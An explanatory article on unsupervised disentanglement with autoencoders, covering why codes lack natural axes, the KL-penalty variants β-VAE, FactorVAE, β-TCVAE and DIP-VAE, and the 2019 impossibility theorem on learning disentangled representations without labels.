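# Unsupervised concept discovery with autoencoders: why their codes are hard to read and why reconstruction is harder than classification

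## What an autoencoder is and why its code has no natural axes

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input from a short internal description, called a code. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into the code, which is usually a list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from it. Training needs no labels because the input is also the target output. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data, remove noise and flag unusual cases, since an input that the network rebuilds badly is probably unlike anything in the training data.

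Researchers have long hoped that the numbers in the code would also match concepts, meaning properties of the input that a person can name and recognise. Unlabelled pictures would then be enough to find out what varies in them. Rebuilding the input does not by itself guarantee this match, as a few lines of algebra show.

### Encoder, code and decoder

Suppose a data set consists of grey pictures, 28 by 28 pixels, each showing one white disc on a black background. Only the disc's horizontal position and size vary. A computer stores each picture as 784 numbers, but two numbers, the disc's horizontal position and its size, are enough to identify it. These are the factors of variation, the properties that change independently across the data set. Both are measured on scales centred at zero, so a position of 0.8 means well to the right and a size of −0.3 means slightly smaller than average.

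An encoder for these pictures is a function E from 784 numbers to two, and a decoder is a function D from two numbers back to 784. The reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt picture D(E(x)) is from the original x. A common choice is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Training adjusts the weights of E and D together until the average loss is small.

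With no restriction, the network could copy all 784 numbers straight through. The restriction that prevents this is called the bottleneck. In the disc example, it is the code's length of two entries. Other autoencoders use longer codes but add noise to them, let only a few entries be active at once, or restrict the code to a fixed vocabulary. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, asks that the code be "useful and meaningful" as well as sufficient for rebuilding the input, but the reconstruction loss measures only how well the input is rebuilt.

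A short code can still be disorderly. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, gives an extreme example. A powerful enough encoder could number the N training pictures from 1 to N and pass on only that number, and a matching decoder could look the picture up. The loss is zero and the code has one entry, but pictures with consecutive numbers need not look alike.

### What it would mean to read a code

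Reading a code means being able to name what each entry stands for and predict how the decoder's output will change when that entry changes. The usual tool is the traversal, a row of decoded outputs made by changing one entry in steps while holding the others fixed. If the disc moves from left to right along the row and keeps its size, "horizontal position" is a fair name for the entry. IEEE's *Disentangled representation learning* describes the ideal code as having one entry for size, another for rotation and another for colour.

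Training with labels can make each entry of a code stand for one named concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that predict an answer through a layer of such entries. These networks are classifiers and don't reconstruct their input. Their training data include concept labels, and an extra loss pushes each entry to match one concept. The layer had 10 entries for grading arthritis in knee x-rays, covering signs such as bone spurs, and 112 for telling apart 200 bird species, covering attributes such as wing colour. At test time, a user can change an entry, for example to indicate that an x-ray shows no bone spur, and see how the prediction changes. Accuracy stayed close to that of a standard network. On the x-rays, the best versions had a slightly lower error, 0.418 against 0.441, while on the birds the best version got 19.9% of species wrong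 against 17.5%.

However, the names come from labels that somebody has to supply. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, lists the cost of annotation first among the method's limits, followed by leakage, where an entry carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named after. The standard model also treats the concepts as independent given the image, so correcting one entry does not change the others. Automatic labels are cheaper, but so far they are a poor substitute. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares two such models on images of skin lesions, one with concepts from clinicians and one with concepts assigned by CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Correcting entries raised accuracy with the clinicians' concepts, but with CLIP's it lowered accuracy, however many entries the user corrected. An autoencoder that found concepts without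 labels would avoid these problems with labels, which is much of its appeal.

### The remixing argument

Suppose training on the disc pictures has gone as well as anyone could wish, and the encoder returns exactly (position, size). A picture with factors (0.8, −0.3) then has the code (0.8, −0.3). Now rotate the code by 45 degrees after the encoder:

first new entry = (position − size) / √2 = 1.1 / 1.414 ≈ 0.78

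second new entry = (position + size) / √2 = 0.5 / 1.414 ≈ 0.35

We then rotate the code back before it enters the decoder. The sum of the two new entries, divided by √2, is 0.8 again, and the second minus the first, divided by √2, is −0.3. The old decoder receives the same input as before and produces exactly the same picture. This holds for every picture in the set, so the reconstruction loss has not changed.

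The new code is much harder to read because each entry now mixes both factors. Raising the first entry by 0.2 changes the disc's position from 0.8 to 0.94 and its size from −0.3 to −0.44. A traversal shows a disc that drifts to the right as it shrinks, and there is no ordinary word for that combined change.

The same argument works for any invertible remixing R of the code, not only a rotation. If we apply R after the encoder E and undo it before the decoder D, the output is D(R⁻¹(R(E(x)))), which is still D(E(x)). R can stretch or skew the code, and it can also bend it if the two networks are flexible enough to compute the distortion. A linear R needs no extra layer, because the last layer of the encoder and the first layer of the decoder can absorb it into their weights (Kalinin, 2026, *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*). The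 remixed network is therefore another setting of the same weights with the same loss, and training from a different random start may well reach it. In this sense, a plain code has no natural axes. A 2019 theorem turned a version of this argument into a general result about learning without labels.

Rotating a code loses no information. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a frozen code. A probe that uses the whole code predicts equally well before and after a rotation because its weights can rotate too, but a probe that uses a single entry may do worse. In the disc example, anyone with position labels can fit the formula (first + second) / √2 and read off the position perfectly, but without labels nothing distinguishes that combination from the infinitely many others.

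Lu makes a claim still found in textbooks, that a narrow bottleneck promotes codes in which different dimensions or directions correspond to separate attributes, such as a speaker's identity and emotional tone. This can be true of directions, as it is in the rotated disc code, but the reconstruction loss gives no reason to expect it of single dimensions, however narrow the code.

The argument shows only that the loss is equal for the clean code and the muddled one. Other influences on training can still favor one code over the other, such as a penalty on large weights, an activation function applied to each entry separately, or noise in the code.

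### Linear autoencoders and principal components

When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the set of best solutions is known exactly and can be described using principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k directions span a k-dimensional subspace, and no other k-dimensional subspace gives a smaller squared reconstruction error.

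A linear autoencoder with k code entries finds the same subspace as PCA but not the same directions inside it. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) explains that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the decoder and encoder leaves their product unchanged. *PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the full set of solutions, in which every best encoder has the form QUᵀ and its decoder the form UQ⁻¹. The columns of U are the first k principal directions, which the data determine, while Q can be any invertible k-by-k matrix.

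In *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, Plaut (2018) trained a linear autoencoder on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, to compress each image's 784 pixel values into 16 code entries. When drawn as images, the decoder's 16 weight vectors looked entirely different from the 16 principal directions. The code entries were correlated and in no order of importance. Shortening the code would have required training a new autoencoder, whereas with PCA one can drop the last components.

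Plaut then recovered the principal directions from the trained weights using a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rotations and stretches. The match was close, except that seven vectors had their signs reversed. The recovery probably worked because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Plaut found helpful. Zhan and colleagues explain that a uniform penalty of this kind restricts Q from any invertible matrix to rotations and reflections, which a singular value decomposition can remove. Unequal penalties on different entries remove this remaining freedom and give the principal axes in order. The same paper reports that these schemes do not carry over to nonlinear autoencoders.

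Even a unique set of axes would not guarantee a readable code. PCA ranks directions by variance in pixel values, and a direction with large variance need not be one that a person can name. For example, a disc's position is easy to name, but sliding the disc across a picture changes the pixels in a way that no single straight direction in pixel space can represent.

### The variational autoencoder

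*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which most later attempts at readable codes build on. For each code entry, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder receives a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise from the standard normal distribution. Because ε is the only source of randomness, training can still compute how the loss changes with μ and σ. The model also fixes a standard normal prior for every entry, which is the distribution the entry follows before any picture is given.

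For one input x, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(z) is the prior, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original input given the code. The first term, averaged over draws from q, rewards good reconstruction. If the decoder's output is a bell curve of fixed variance s² around the rebuilt picture, this term equals minus the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant. The second term, the KL penalty, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q(z|x) from the prior, and it penalizes information in the code. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Together, the two terms are a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to x. Later versions multiply the KL penalty by a weight β, which is 1 in the original.

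For bell curves the penalty has an exact formula, which Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive step by step. For a single entry one averages log q(z) − log p(z) over draws from q. That difference is −ln σ − (z − μ)²/2σ² + z²/2. The average of (z − μ)² is σ² and the average of z² is μ² + σ², so

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

and the penalty for a whole code with independent noise is the sum over its entries. An entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 costs ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. The shifted mean accounts for 0.50 of that and the narrowed spread for 0.32. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, and if it has those values for every picture it carries no information about any of them. Narrowing the spread to 0.1 while keeping the mean at 1 raises the cost to 2.31 nats, and as σ approaches zero the cost grows without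 limit. A noise-free code would be infinitely expensive.

Noise changes what the network learns because it makes it matter which pictures have neighbouring codes. The earlier encoder, which merely numbers its pictures, could place 10,000 discs in random order between −1 and 1, at a spacing of 0.0002. This works perfectly in a plain autoencoder, but in a VAE the noise has to be narrower than the spacing. At σ = 0.00005, about one draw in twenty still lands closer to a neighbouring picture's code than to its own, and the penalty is already at least 9.4 nats. With the discs in random order, each of those draws decodes to the wrong disc. If neighbouring discs looked alike, these errors would hardly affect the reconstruction, so the noise could be wider and the penalty lower. Training therefore favours layouts in which nearby codes decode to similar pictures.

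The same pressure determines which differences get into the code at all. Where the code distributions of several inputs overlap, the best decoder under squared error outputs a blurry weighted average of those inputs. Kalinin solves the smallest case exactly, with two equally common pictures at distance 2a from each other and one code entry. The best solution gives the pictures different code distributions only if a² is greater than βs². Below that threshold, both pictures receive the same distribution and the entry carries no information, a failure known as posterior collapse. Distance here means pixel difference, so the code can lose a detail that matters to a person but alters few pixels.

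The KL penalty removes part of the freedom to remix the code. Shifting or stretching a code now changes the total loss, and Kalinin shows that in an ideally trained VAE each entry, taken over the whole data set and with its noise included, has mean zero and variance one. Rotating the code would leave the total loss unchanged if the noise could rotate with it, because the prior is equally spread in all directions. In the standard VAE the noise cannot rotate this way, because it is independent from entry to entry. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, prove that in a linear VAE this restriction is enough to pick out the principal components themselves, provided that no two of them have equal variance. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) measures the effect in one trained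 model. Rotating the code raised the paper's error budget from 0.000 to 0.474 nats with the best independent noise, but made no difference when the noise could be correlated across entries.

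## Penalties that push each code entry towards one factor, 2016 to 2018

The KL penalty of a standard VAE already favours some codes over others that rebuild the input equally well. Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups tried to strengthen this effect until each code entry changed with only one factor of variation, a property known as disentanglement. They used no labels and changed only the loss.

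Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at DeepMind took the idea partly from neuroscience. Their 2016 paper, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, drew on a theory that the brain's visual system removes redundancy and learns statistically independent components of visual input. Infants also learn without labels, from objects that move and turn smoothly. The group guessed that a VAE under similar pressures would learn similar concepts.

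### The β-VAE

The pressure they chose was a heavier KL penalty. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, start from a constrained problem: rebuild the input as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the prior below a fixed limit. The usual way to handle such a limit is to replace it with a price, β, per nat of divergence. Training then maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

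The β-VAE sets β above 1, and the right value depends heavily on the data. The 2017 paper used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

Suppose that one code entry adds 1.5 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 1, using the entry lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than 1.5 nats. At β = 4, the reduction must exceed 6 nats. For a decoder with a fixed variance of 1, the reconstruction loss is half the squared error, so the entry must correct more than three pixels that would otherwise come out black instead of white at β = 1, and more than twelve at β = 4. An entry that encodes the position of a disc easily meets the higher threshold, but one that encodes a small mark on the disc may not.

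A heavier penalty on information does not obviously make entries line up with factors. The 2017 paper argues that the prior treats the entries as independent, so a stronger pull towards it should favour independent entries, and that a code that can hold little information should describe the data as compactly as possible. If independent factors generated the data, the most compact description might consist of those factors. The paper warns that independence is not enough, since PCA also produces independent components, which generally do not match the factors.

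### Test pictures with known factors

Researchers can check whether entries match factors only if they know the factors, so they used image sets built by varying a few properties systematically.

| Image set | Factors and number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, rotation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| 3D Shapes (Shapes3D) | floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, size 8, shape 4, viewing angle 15 | 480,000 |
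| Cars3D | car model 183, viewing direction 24, camera height 4 | 17,568 |
| SmallNORB | toy category 5, toy within the category 10, camera height 9, viewing direction 18, lighting 6 | 48,600 |

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released *dSprites*, the image set that the β-VAE work had used. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and show white squares, ellipses and hearts on black. Burgess and Kim (2018) added colour and depth in *3D Shapes Dataset*, which shows one solid object in a simple room. Cars3D contains rendered images of cars, and SmallNORB contains greyscale photographs of toys. The papers that introduced the new penalties took their measurements mainly on dSprites and 3D Shapes, and later comparisons also used Cars3D and SmallNORB.

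In dSprites and 3D Shapes, every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, and nothing else varies. A researcher can therefore fix one factor, such as size, vary the others and check which code entries stay constant, which is how most disentanglement scores work. Because every combination occurs equally often, the factors are also independent, so a code whose entries each follow one factor has independent entries. This suits methods that reward independence, but the factors in photographs are rarely independent. Kim and Mnih (2018) concede in *Disentangling by Factorising* that one factor per entry is a simplistic definition, better suited to synthetic data than to most realistic data.

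On dSprites, a β-VAE with ten entries and β = 4 used five of them. One followed horizontal position, one vertical position and one size. Two more shared rotation, roughly as the sine and cosine of the angle, and the other five carried no information. In a plain VAE, all entries but one mixed at least two factors. Higgins and colleagues scored each model by how accurately a linear classifier could tell which factor had stayed fixed. The β-VAE scored 99.23%, PCA 84.9% and the plain VAE 61.58%. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model encodes every factor, because Kim and Mnih later trained a β-VAE that got one while ignoring rotation.

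The chair and face datasets had no list of true factors to check against, so the evidence consisted of traversals. The β-VAE gave separate entries to a chair's viewing angle, width and leg style, whereas the plain VAE mixed width with leg style. The β-VAE could also draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that was not in the data. On the celebrity photographs, one entry changed skin colour and another changed image saturation. A third turned an elderly man into a younger woman, changing both age and gender, which most people would count as two concepts.

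The score also depended on how smoothly the data varied. It fell when Higgins and colleagues used fewer factor values from dSprites, so that neighbouring pictures differed more. The same network performed well with about 55% of the set when the steps between values stayed small, so the smaller number of pictures does not fully explain the fall.

### Letting factors in one at a time

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why each entry lined up with one factor. They began with pictures of a blurry blob that varied only in its two coordinates. A plain VAE spread the two coordinates over four entries, and at some points in its traversals a small change in the code made the blob jump or appear twice. With β = 150, the network used two entries and the blob moved smoothly. The heavier penalty strengthened the VAE's usual pressure to give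 similar pictures neighbouring codes.

This explains why the code is smooth but not why its axes line up with the factors, since a smooth code stays smooth when rotated. Burgess and colleagues proposed a second mechanism for the alignment. Some factors matter more to the reconstruction, so the best code records them with less noise. A VAE adds noise to each code entry independently, so it can record two factors with different precision only if they lie along separate axes, and mixing them would waste capacity.

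They tested part of this on dSprites with a network that received the true factors instead of the picture. It could vary only how much noise it added to each factor, while training held the total KL divergence near a target that rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the network transmitted only position. It began to transmit size at about 6 nats. By 7.3 nats the rebuilt shapes had the right size, by 15.4 the right outline and by 23.8 the right rotation.

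The experiment shows the order in which factors become worth encoding despite the penalty. It cannot show that an encoder would extract those factors from pixels, because the network was not required to do so. Horizontal and vertical position also received equal capacity throughout, so differences in importance do not explain why the codes that Higgins and colleagues found used those two axes rather than a pair of diagonals.

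The practical result was a capacity schedule. Instead of a fixed price, the loss has a target C for the KL divergence, and training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

With γ = 1000, the divergence stays close to C. For dSprites, C rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. At first the code can hold only position. As C rises, the model can encode other factors in unused entries. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls this model AnnealedVAE.

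On a coloured version of dSprites, separate entries controlled vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation. Three more entries shared colour, and two were unused. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye, unlike those of the β-VAE with a fixed high penalty weight. On the chairs, varying a single entry changed one or a few recognisable features, but Burgess and colleagues said it was unclear what the right axes would be.

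### What the KL penalty consists of

A single weight β scales the whole KL divergence. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) split the divergence into parts that have different effects.

Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole data set, that is, the average of q(z|x) over all pictures x. Let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of entry j on its own, and write ∏q(zⱼ) for the product of these, which is what q(z) would be if the entries were independent. For any code z drawn for a picture x, one can add and subtract the same logarithms:

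log q(z|x) − log p(z) = [log q(z|x) − log q(z)] + [log q(z) − log ∏q(zⱼ)] + [log ∏q(zⱼ) − log p(z)]

The prior is itself a product over entries, so the last bracket is a sum with one term per entry. Averaging over pictures and draws gives

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between picture and code, or how much one can learn from the code about which picture went in. The divergence between q(z) and ∏q(zⱼ) is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the entries are independent. The final sum adds up how far each entry's own distribution is from the bell curve of the prior.

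Telling the 737,280 dSprites pictures apart takes ln 737,280, or about 13.5 nats, so I(x; z) cannot be larger than that. In Burgess and colleagues' network the three terms added up to 23.8 nats, so the other two must have contributed at least 10.3. Because the factors, and therefore the entries, were independent in that network, this excess came from the per-entry divergence. With little noise, 32 separate positions give an entry a distribution with a row of spikes, which is a poor match for a bell curve.

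A penalty on total correlation can discourage a code whose entries mix factors. Suppose the disc pictures from earlier have positions and sizes spread evenly over a square, and ignore the noise. The clean code, with one entry for position and one for size, has a total correlation of zero. Rotating it by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, where one entry can be extreme only if the other is near the middle, and total correlation rises to 0.31 nats. But if position and size follow bell curves of equal width, the cloud of codes is round, and total correlation stays at zero after rotation.

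The split also explains why a high β is wasteful. Multiplying the whole KL divergence by 4 quadruples the penalty on dependence between entries, but also the penalty on information about the picture, which the decoder needs.

### Penalising dependence alone

Chen and colleagues, with β-TCVAE, and Kim and Mnih, with FactorVAE, independently chose to put the extra weight on total correlation only. Both losses keep the full KL penalty at weight 1 and add a separate penalty on total correlation. β-TCVAE gives total correlation a total weight of β, while FactorVAE adds γ to the original 1, so the two losses are the same when γ = β − 1. The two methods estimate total correlation differently.

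The estimate is difficult because q(z) depends on every picture in the data set. Computing it exactly for one dSprites code would mean evaluating 737,280 bell curves, and training needs it at every step. Averaging over a small random batch also fails. Most pictures give the code a probability near zero, and the batch will almost certainly miss the one picture that produced it. Chen and colleagues make sure that picture is in the sum. For a batch of M pictures out of N, they estimate q(z) for each code in the batch as

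(1 / NM) Σ q(z | xₘ), summed over the M pictures in the batch

The estimate of log q(z) is biased downward, but it needs no second network and no extra setting to tune.

FactorVAE trains a discriminator network alongside the VAE. The discriminator learns to distinguish genuine codes from shuffled ones, in which each entry comes from a different picture in the batch. Shuffling removes any dependence between entries but preserves each entry's distribution. If D is the probability that the discriminator gives to a code being genuine, the average of log(D / (1 − D)) over genuine codes estimates the total correlation. When the entries are independent, the discriminator cannot distinguish the two kinds of code, so D is one half and the estimate is zero. A genuine code with D = 0.9 contributes ln 9, or 2.2 nats. Kim and Mnih found that the estimate was consistently below the true value, although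 the true value still fell during training. This may partly explain why their best weights on dSprites were 35 to 40, while Chen and colleagues settled on β = 6.

On dSprites, the best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 over ten random starts on Kim and Mnih's own disentanglement score, against about 0.73 for the best β-VAE, with nearly the same reconstruction error. Both models captured position and size but captured rotation and shape less well. On 3D Shapes, their best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error (3515 against 3570). Both models separated all six factors in their best runs, but many other runs failed to separate shape from size.

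Chen and colleagues also found large differences between random starts. The median β-TCVAE run on dSprites scored higher than the other methods, but half of the runs could still do badly. Averaged over 40 starts, models with lower total correlation had higher scores, and the link was stronger for β-TCVAE than for the β-VAE. On the chairs, β-TCVAE found two properties that the β-VAE had missed, the material and the rotation of a swivel base. On the celebrity photographs, Chen and colleagues count 15 attributes, but some share a code entry, such as glasses with moustaches and smiles with shadows. One number stands for glasses at one end of its range and a moustache at the other, which someone reading the code would have to learn.

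*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced DIP-VAE, short for disentangled inferred prior. It needs less computation because it penalises covariance, which is easy to compute from a single batch. The loss adds the square of every covariance between two different code entries and the squared gap between each entry's variance and 1. Without the variance term, the network could reduce the covariances by shrinking the whole code.

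The first version of DIP-VAE, DIP-VAE-I, applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and the second, DIP-VAE-II, applies it to the codes with their noise included. When the code has more entries than the data have factors, DIP-VAE-I still pushes every entry's mean to vary, so a factor may end up split across several entries. DIP-VAE-II lets a spare entry reach variance 1 with noise alone.

Kumar and colleagues report better disentanglement than the β-VAE, with generated samples as good as a plain VAE's. But covariance can miss dependence that total correlation detects. In the evenly spread disc example with both factors on the same scale, the rotated code has zero covariance, so DIP-VAE's penalty cannot detect the 0.31 nats of dependence. Kumar and colleagues mention that higher moments, such as skew, could also be matched, but their method does not go beyond covariance.

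### Blur and posterior collapse

A strong KL penalty visibly blurs reconstructions, and the blur grows with β as the encoder widens its noise. In Kalinin's two-picture model, raising β from 1 to 4 doubles how far apart the pictures must be to be distinguishable from the code.

Blur also makes it harder to choose a model. Higgins and colleagues found that the sharpest reconstructions tended to come from codes that mixed factors together, while codes that separated them well often gave blurry pictures. Choosing the VAE with the lowest reconstruction loss may therefore mean discarding one with a more readable code.

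The other drawback is posterior collapse. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, call an entry collapsed when its average KL divergence from the prior is close to zero. Some collapse is desirable, because a ten-entry code for pictures with five factors should leave some entries unused, and these are easy to spot and ignore. Collapse is harmful when the penalty eliminates an entry that carried a real factor, as in Kim and Mnih's model that failed to encode rotation.

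Too strong a penalty can make code entries mix factors again. If fewer entries stay active than there are factors, the remaining ones have to combine factors to describe the data. Consistent with this, Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement rose with β, peaked, and then fell.

FactorVAE puts the extra weight on total correlation, so it does not further penalize information about the picture, and its reconstructions were barely worse than a plain VAE's. But low total correlation does not guarantee a useful code. Kim and Mnih point out that total correlation is also zero when all of a code's entries have collapsed or only one is active.

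Lang and colleagues combine the capacity target of Burgess and colleagues with FactorVAE's penalty in one loss, so that one setting controls how much information passes through the code and another controls how that information is divided among the entries. They argue that a tight bottleneck suits images better than tables of measurements, because neighbouring pixels hold much of the same information, while each column of a table may add something new. On seven image and tabular data sets, they report a better overall balance between separation and reconstruction than five other VAE models.

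### Information loss at high β and the λβ-VAE

Vu, Wan and Wei (February 2026) analysed the falling side of the inverted U in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*. They studied a linear VAE in which all distributions are bell curves and the decoder learns its own noise level. They proved that for any β above 1, repeatedly applying the conditions for an optimum shrinks the encoder's weights to zero, so the code carries no information about the factors. Common disentanglement scores then fall to zero, because they measure how much more information one entry carries about a factor than the next best entry does.

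The threshold is exactly 1 because, in this model, the best decoder's reconstruction loss equals the uncertainty about the input that remains once the code is known. Each nat of information in the code therefore lowers the loss by exactly one nat, but adds at least β nats to the penalty. At β = 4, an entry with an unweighted penalty of 1.5 nats adds 6 nats to the objective and lowers the reconstruction loss by at most 1.5.

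Image models usually avoid this collapse because their decoders score each pixel separately. One nat of information about a sprite's position can correct dozens of pixels, and each correction lowers the loss. The theorem explains how collapse can happen but does not predict the β at which it begins for images, and β = 4 had worked well on dSprites.

The proposed remedy, the λβ-VAE, adds a second reconstruction term to the β-VAE loss, equal to λ times the squared error between the input and its reconstruction. Because this term has a fixed weight, the decoder in the linear model can no longer make the penalty for errors small by raising its noise level. Vu and colleagues simulated this case with 100 input values, 10 code entries and 5 factors, running 50 trials for each setting. The scores dropped abruptly to zero above β = 1 without the extra term, but with it the code still carried information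 about the factors at β = 32.

They then trained convolutional networks with 15 code entries on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-real, which contains camera images of a robot arm moving objects. Each network trained for 150,000 steps as an ordinary β-VAE, with β between 1 and 256, and then for another 50,000 steps with λ between 0 and 32. They ran every setting with ten random starts. With λ at 0, the scores peaked at intermediate β and then declined. The decline was more gradual than in the linear model and most severe on MPI3D-real. At high β, a positive λ improved reconstruction and kept the scores from collapsing.

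Adding a squared-error term works in the same direction as lowering β. If the decoder's variance is fixed at 1, the reconstruction loss is already half the squared error, so adding λ times the squared error has the same effect as dividing β by 1 + 2λ. A model with β = 32 and λ = 4 is then equivalent to a β-VAE with β of about 3.6. The match is not exact for the image networks, which used a different pixel loss. Beating a β-VAE at the same high β is therefore weaker evidence for the method than beating one at its best β. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a code can keep all its information about the factors and still have entries that match none of them.

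## The 2019 impossibility theorem and the test of 12,000 models

The penalties on KL divergence, total correlation and covariance all use only unlabelled pictures. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no method of this kind can succeed on every data set, however many pictures it gets. They then trained more than 12,000 models to test how well these methods work in practice.

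### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns data that come about in two steps. First, chance fixes two or more independent factors, each with a continuous distribution. Then a fixed rule, G, turns the factors into a picture. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f that replace the factors with new numbers in such a way that

- the new numbers have exactly the same joint distribution as the factors, and
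- at almost every point, each new number depends on every factor.

The first condition makes this result stronger than the remixing argument for plain autoencoders. The penalties in a VAE and its successors can detect a remix that changes the distribution of the codes, such as the rotation that turned the evenly filled square of disc positions and sizes into a diamond. Locatello and colleagues avoid changing the distribution by bending the square into a round cloud, rotating the cloud and then bending it back into a square.

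Take two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value is equally likely, and a picture with factors (0.9, 0.5).

1. Replace each factor with the standard normal value of the same rank. A factor of 0.9 is higher than 90% of cases, and so is a normal value of 1.28. The normal value for 0.5 is 0. This gives (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91). The cloud of normal values is round, so the rotation does not change its distribution.
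3. Turn each normal value back into its rank. A value of 0.91 is higher than about 82% of cases, so the new code is (0.82, 0.82).

These steps map the square onto itself and leave the data spread as evenly as before. Total correlation is zero for both codes, so a penalty on dependence is the same for both. But each coordinate of the new code depends on both factors. If the second factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the first stays at 0.9, the code moves from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.50, 0.97).

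The general proof has the same steps. If the factors are not uniform, one first converts each value to its rank. With more than two factors, any rotation or reflection works if its matrix has no zero entries, and there are infinitely many of these.

This gives a second model of the data, which draws the new numbers from the same distribution, undoes f and then applies G. It produces each picture with the same probability as the first model does. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell which set of numbers is real, and a code that separates one set mixes the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that more data would not help. With unlimited labelled data, by contrast, even a classifier that just copies the labels of the most similar examples approaches the best possible accuracy.

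The theorem does not strictly cover dSprites or 3D Shapes, whose factors each take only a few values. But the same problem arises, because each combination of values still occurs exactly once after any reshuffling of the combinations.

### An older result about mixed signals

Statisticians had known of the problem for two decades. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent signals from mixtures, such as separate voices from several microphones in one room. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that recovery is possible if the mixing is linear and the signals do not follow bell curves. For example, two evenly spread factors fill a square, and mixing them linearly always changes that square, so the mixing can be detected.

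Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. One of their constructions works for any two variables, including correlated ones such as height and weight. Replacing each person's weight with its rank among people of the same height gives a number that is independent of height but, together with height, still determines the weight. Keeping weight and replacing height with its rank among people of the same weight works equally well, and independence gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other. By the same construction, any measured quantity can pass for an independent component, even the brightness of a single pixel.

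Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and call their theorem perhaps unsurprising. They added an explicit construction in which every number in the second code depends on every factor, so that code is completely entangled.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but real pictures have structure, and real training methods tend to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. These tendencies, called inductive biases, can come from the network's architecture, the form of its noise or the optimiser. Locatello and colleagues stress that a method can succeed only if it favours particular solutions and the data is such that those solutions match the true factors.

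The uniform example shows why both are necessary. Near the edges of the square, f is steep. At (0.999, 0.5), the first new number changes nearly eight times as fast as the first factor. A decoder for the mixed code has to undo f, and the inverse is just as steep in places, so a training method that favours gentle decoders could select the clean code. But if the factors follow bell curves of equal width, f is a plain rotation with no steep regions, and favouring gentle decoders doesn't help.

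The theorem also assumes that the pictures come with no further information, such as which ones were taken one after another. The proof covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### Two ways to score a code

Testing whether the inductive biases of real VAEs are enough to separate the factors requires a way to score codes. Locatello and colleagues used six disentanglement scores, all of which require the true factors. Two of them, one from Higgins and colleagues and one from Kim and Mnih, measure how well a simple classifier can tell which factor stayed fixed in a batch of pictures. The SAP score, from the DIP-VAE paper, is the difference between how well the best and second-best code entries predict a factor. Modularity measures whether each entry carries information about only one factor. The other two are the mutual information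 gap and DCI disentanglement.

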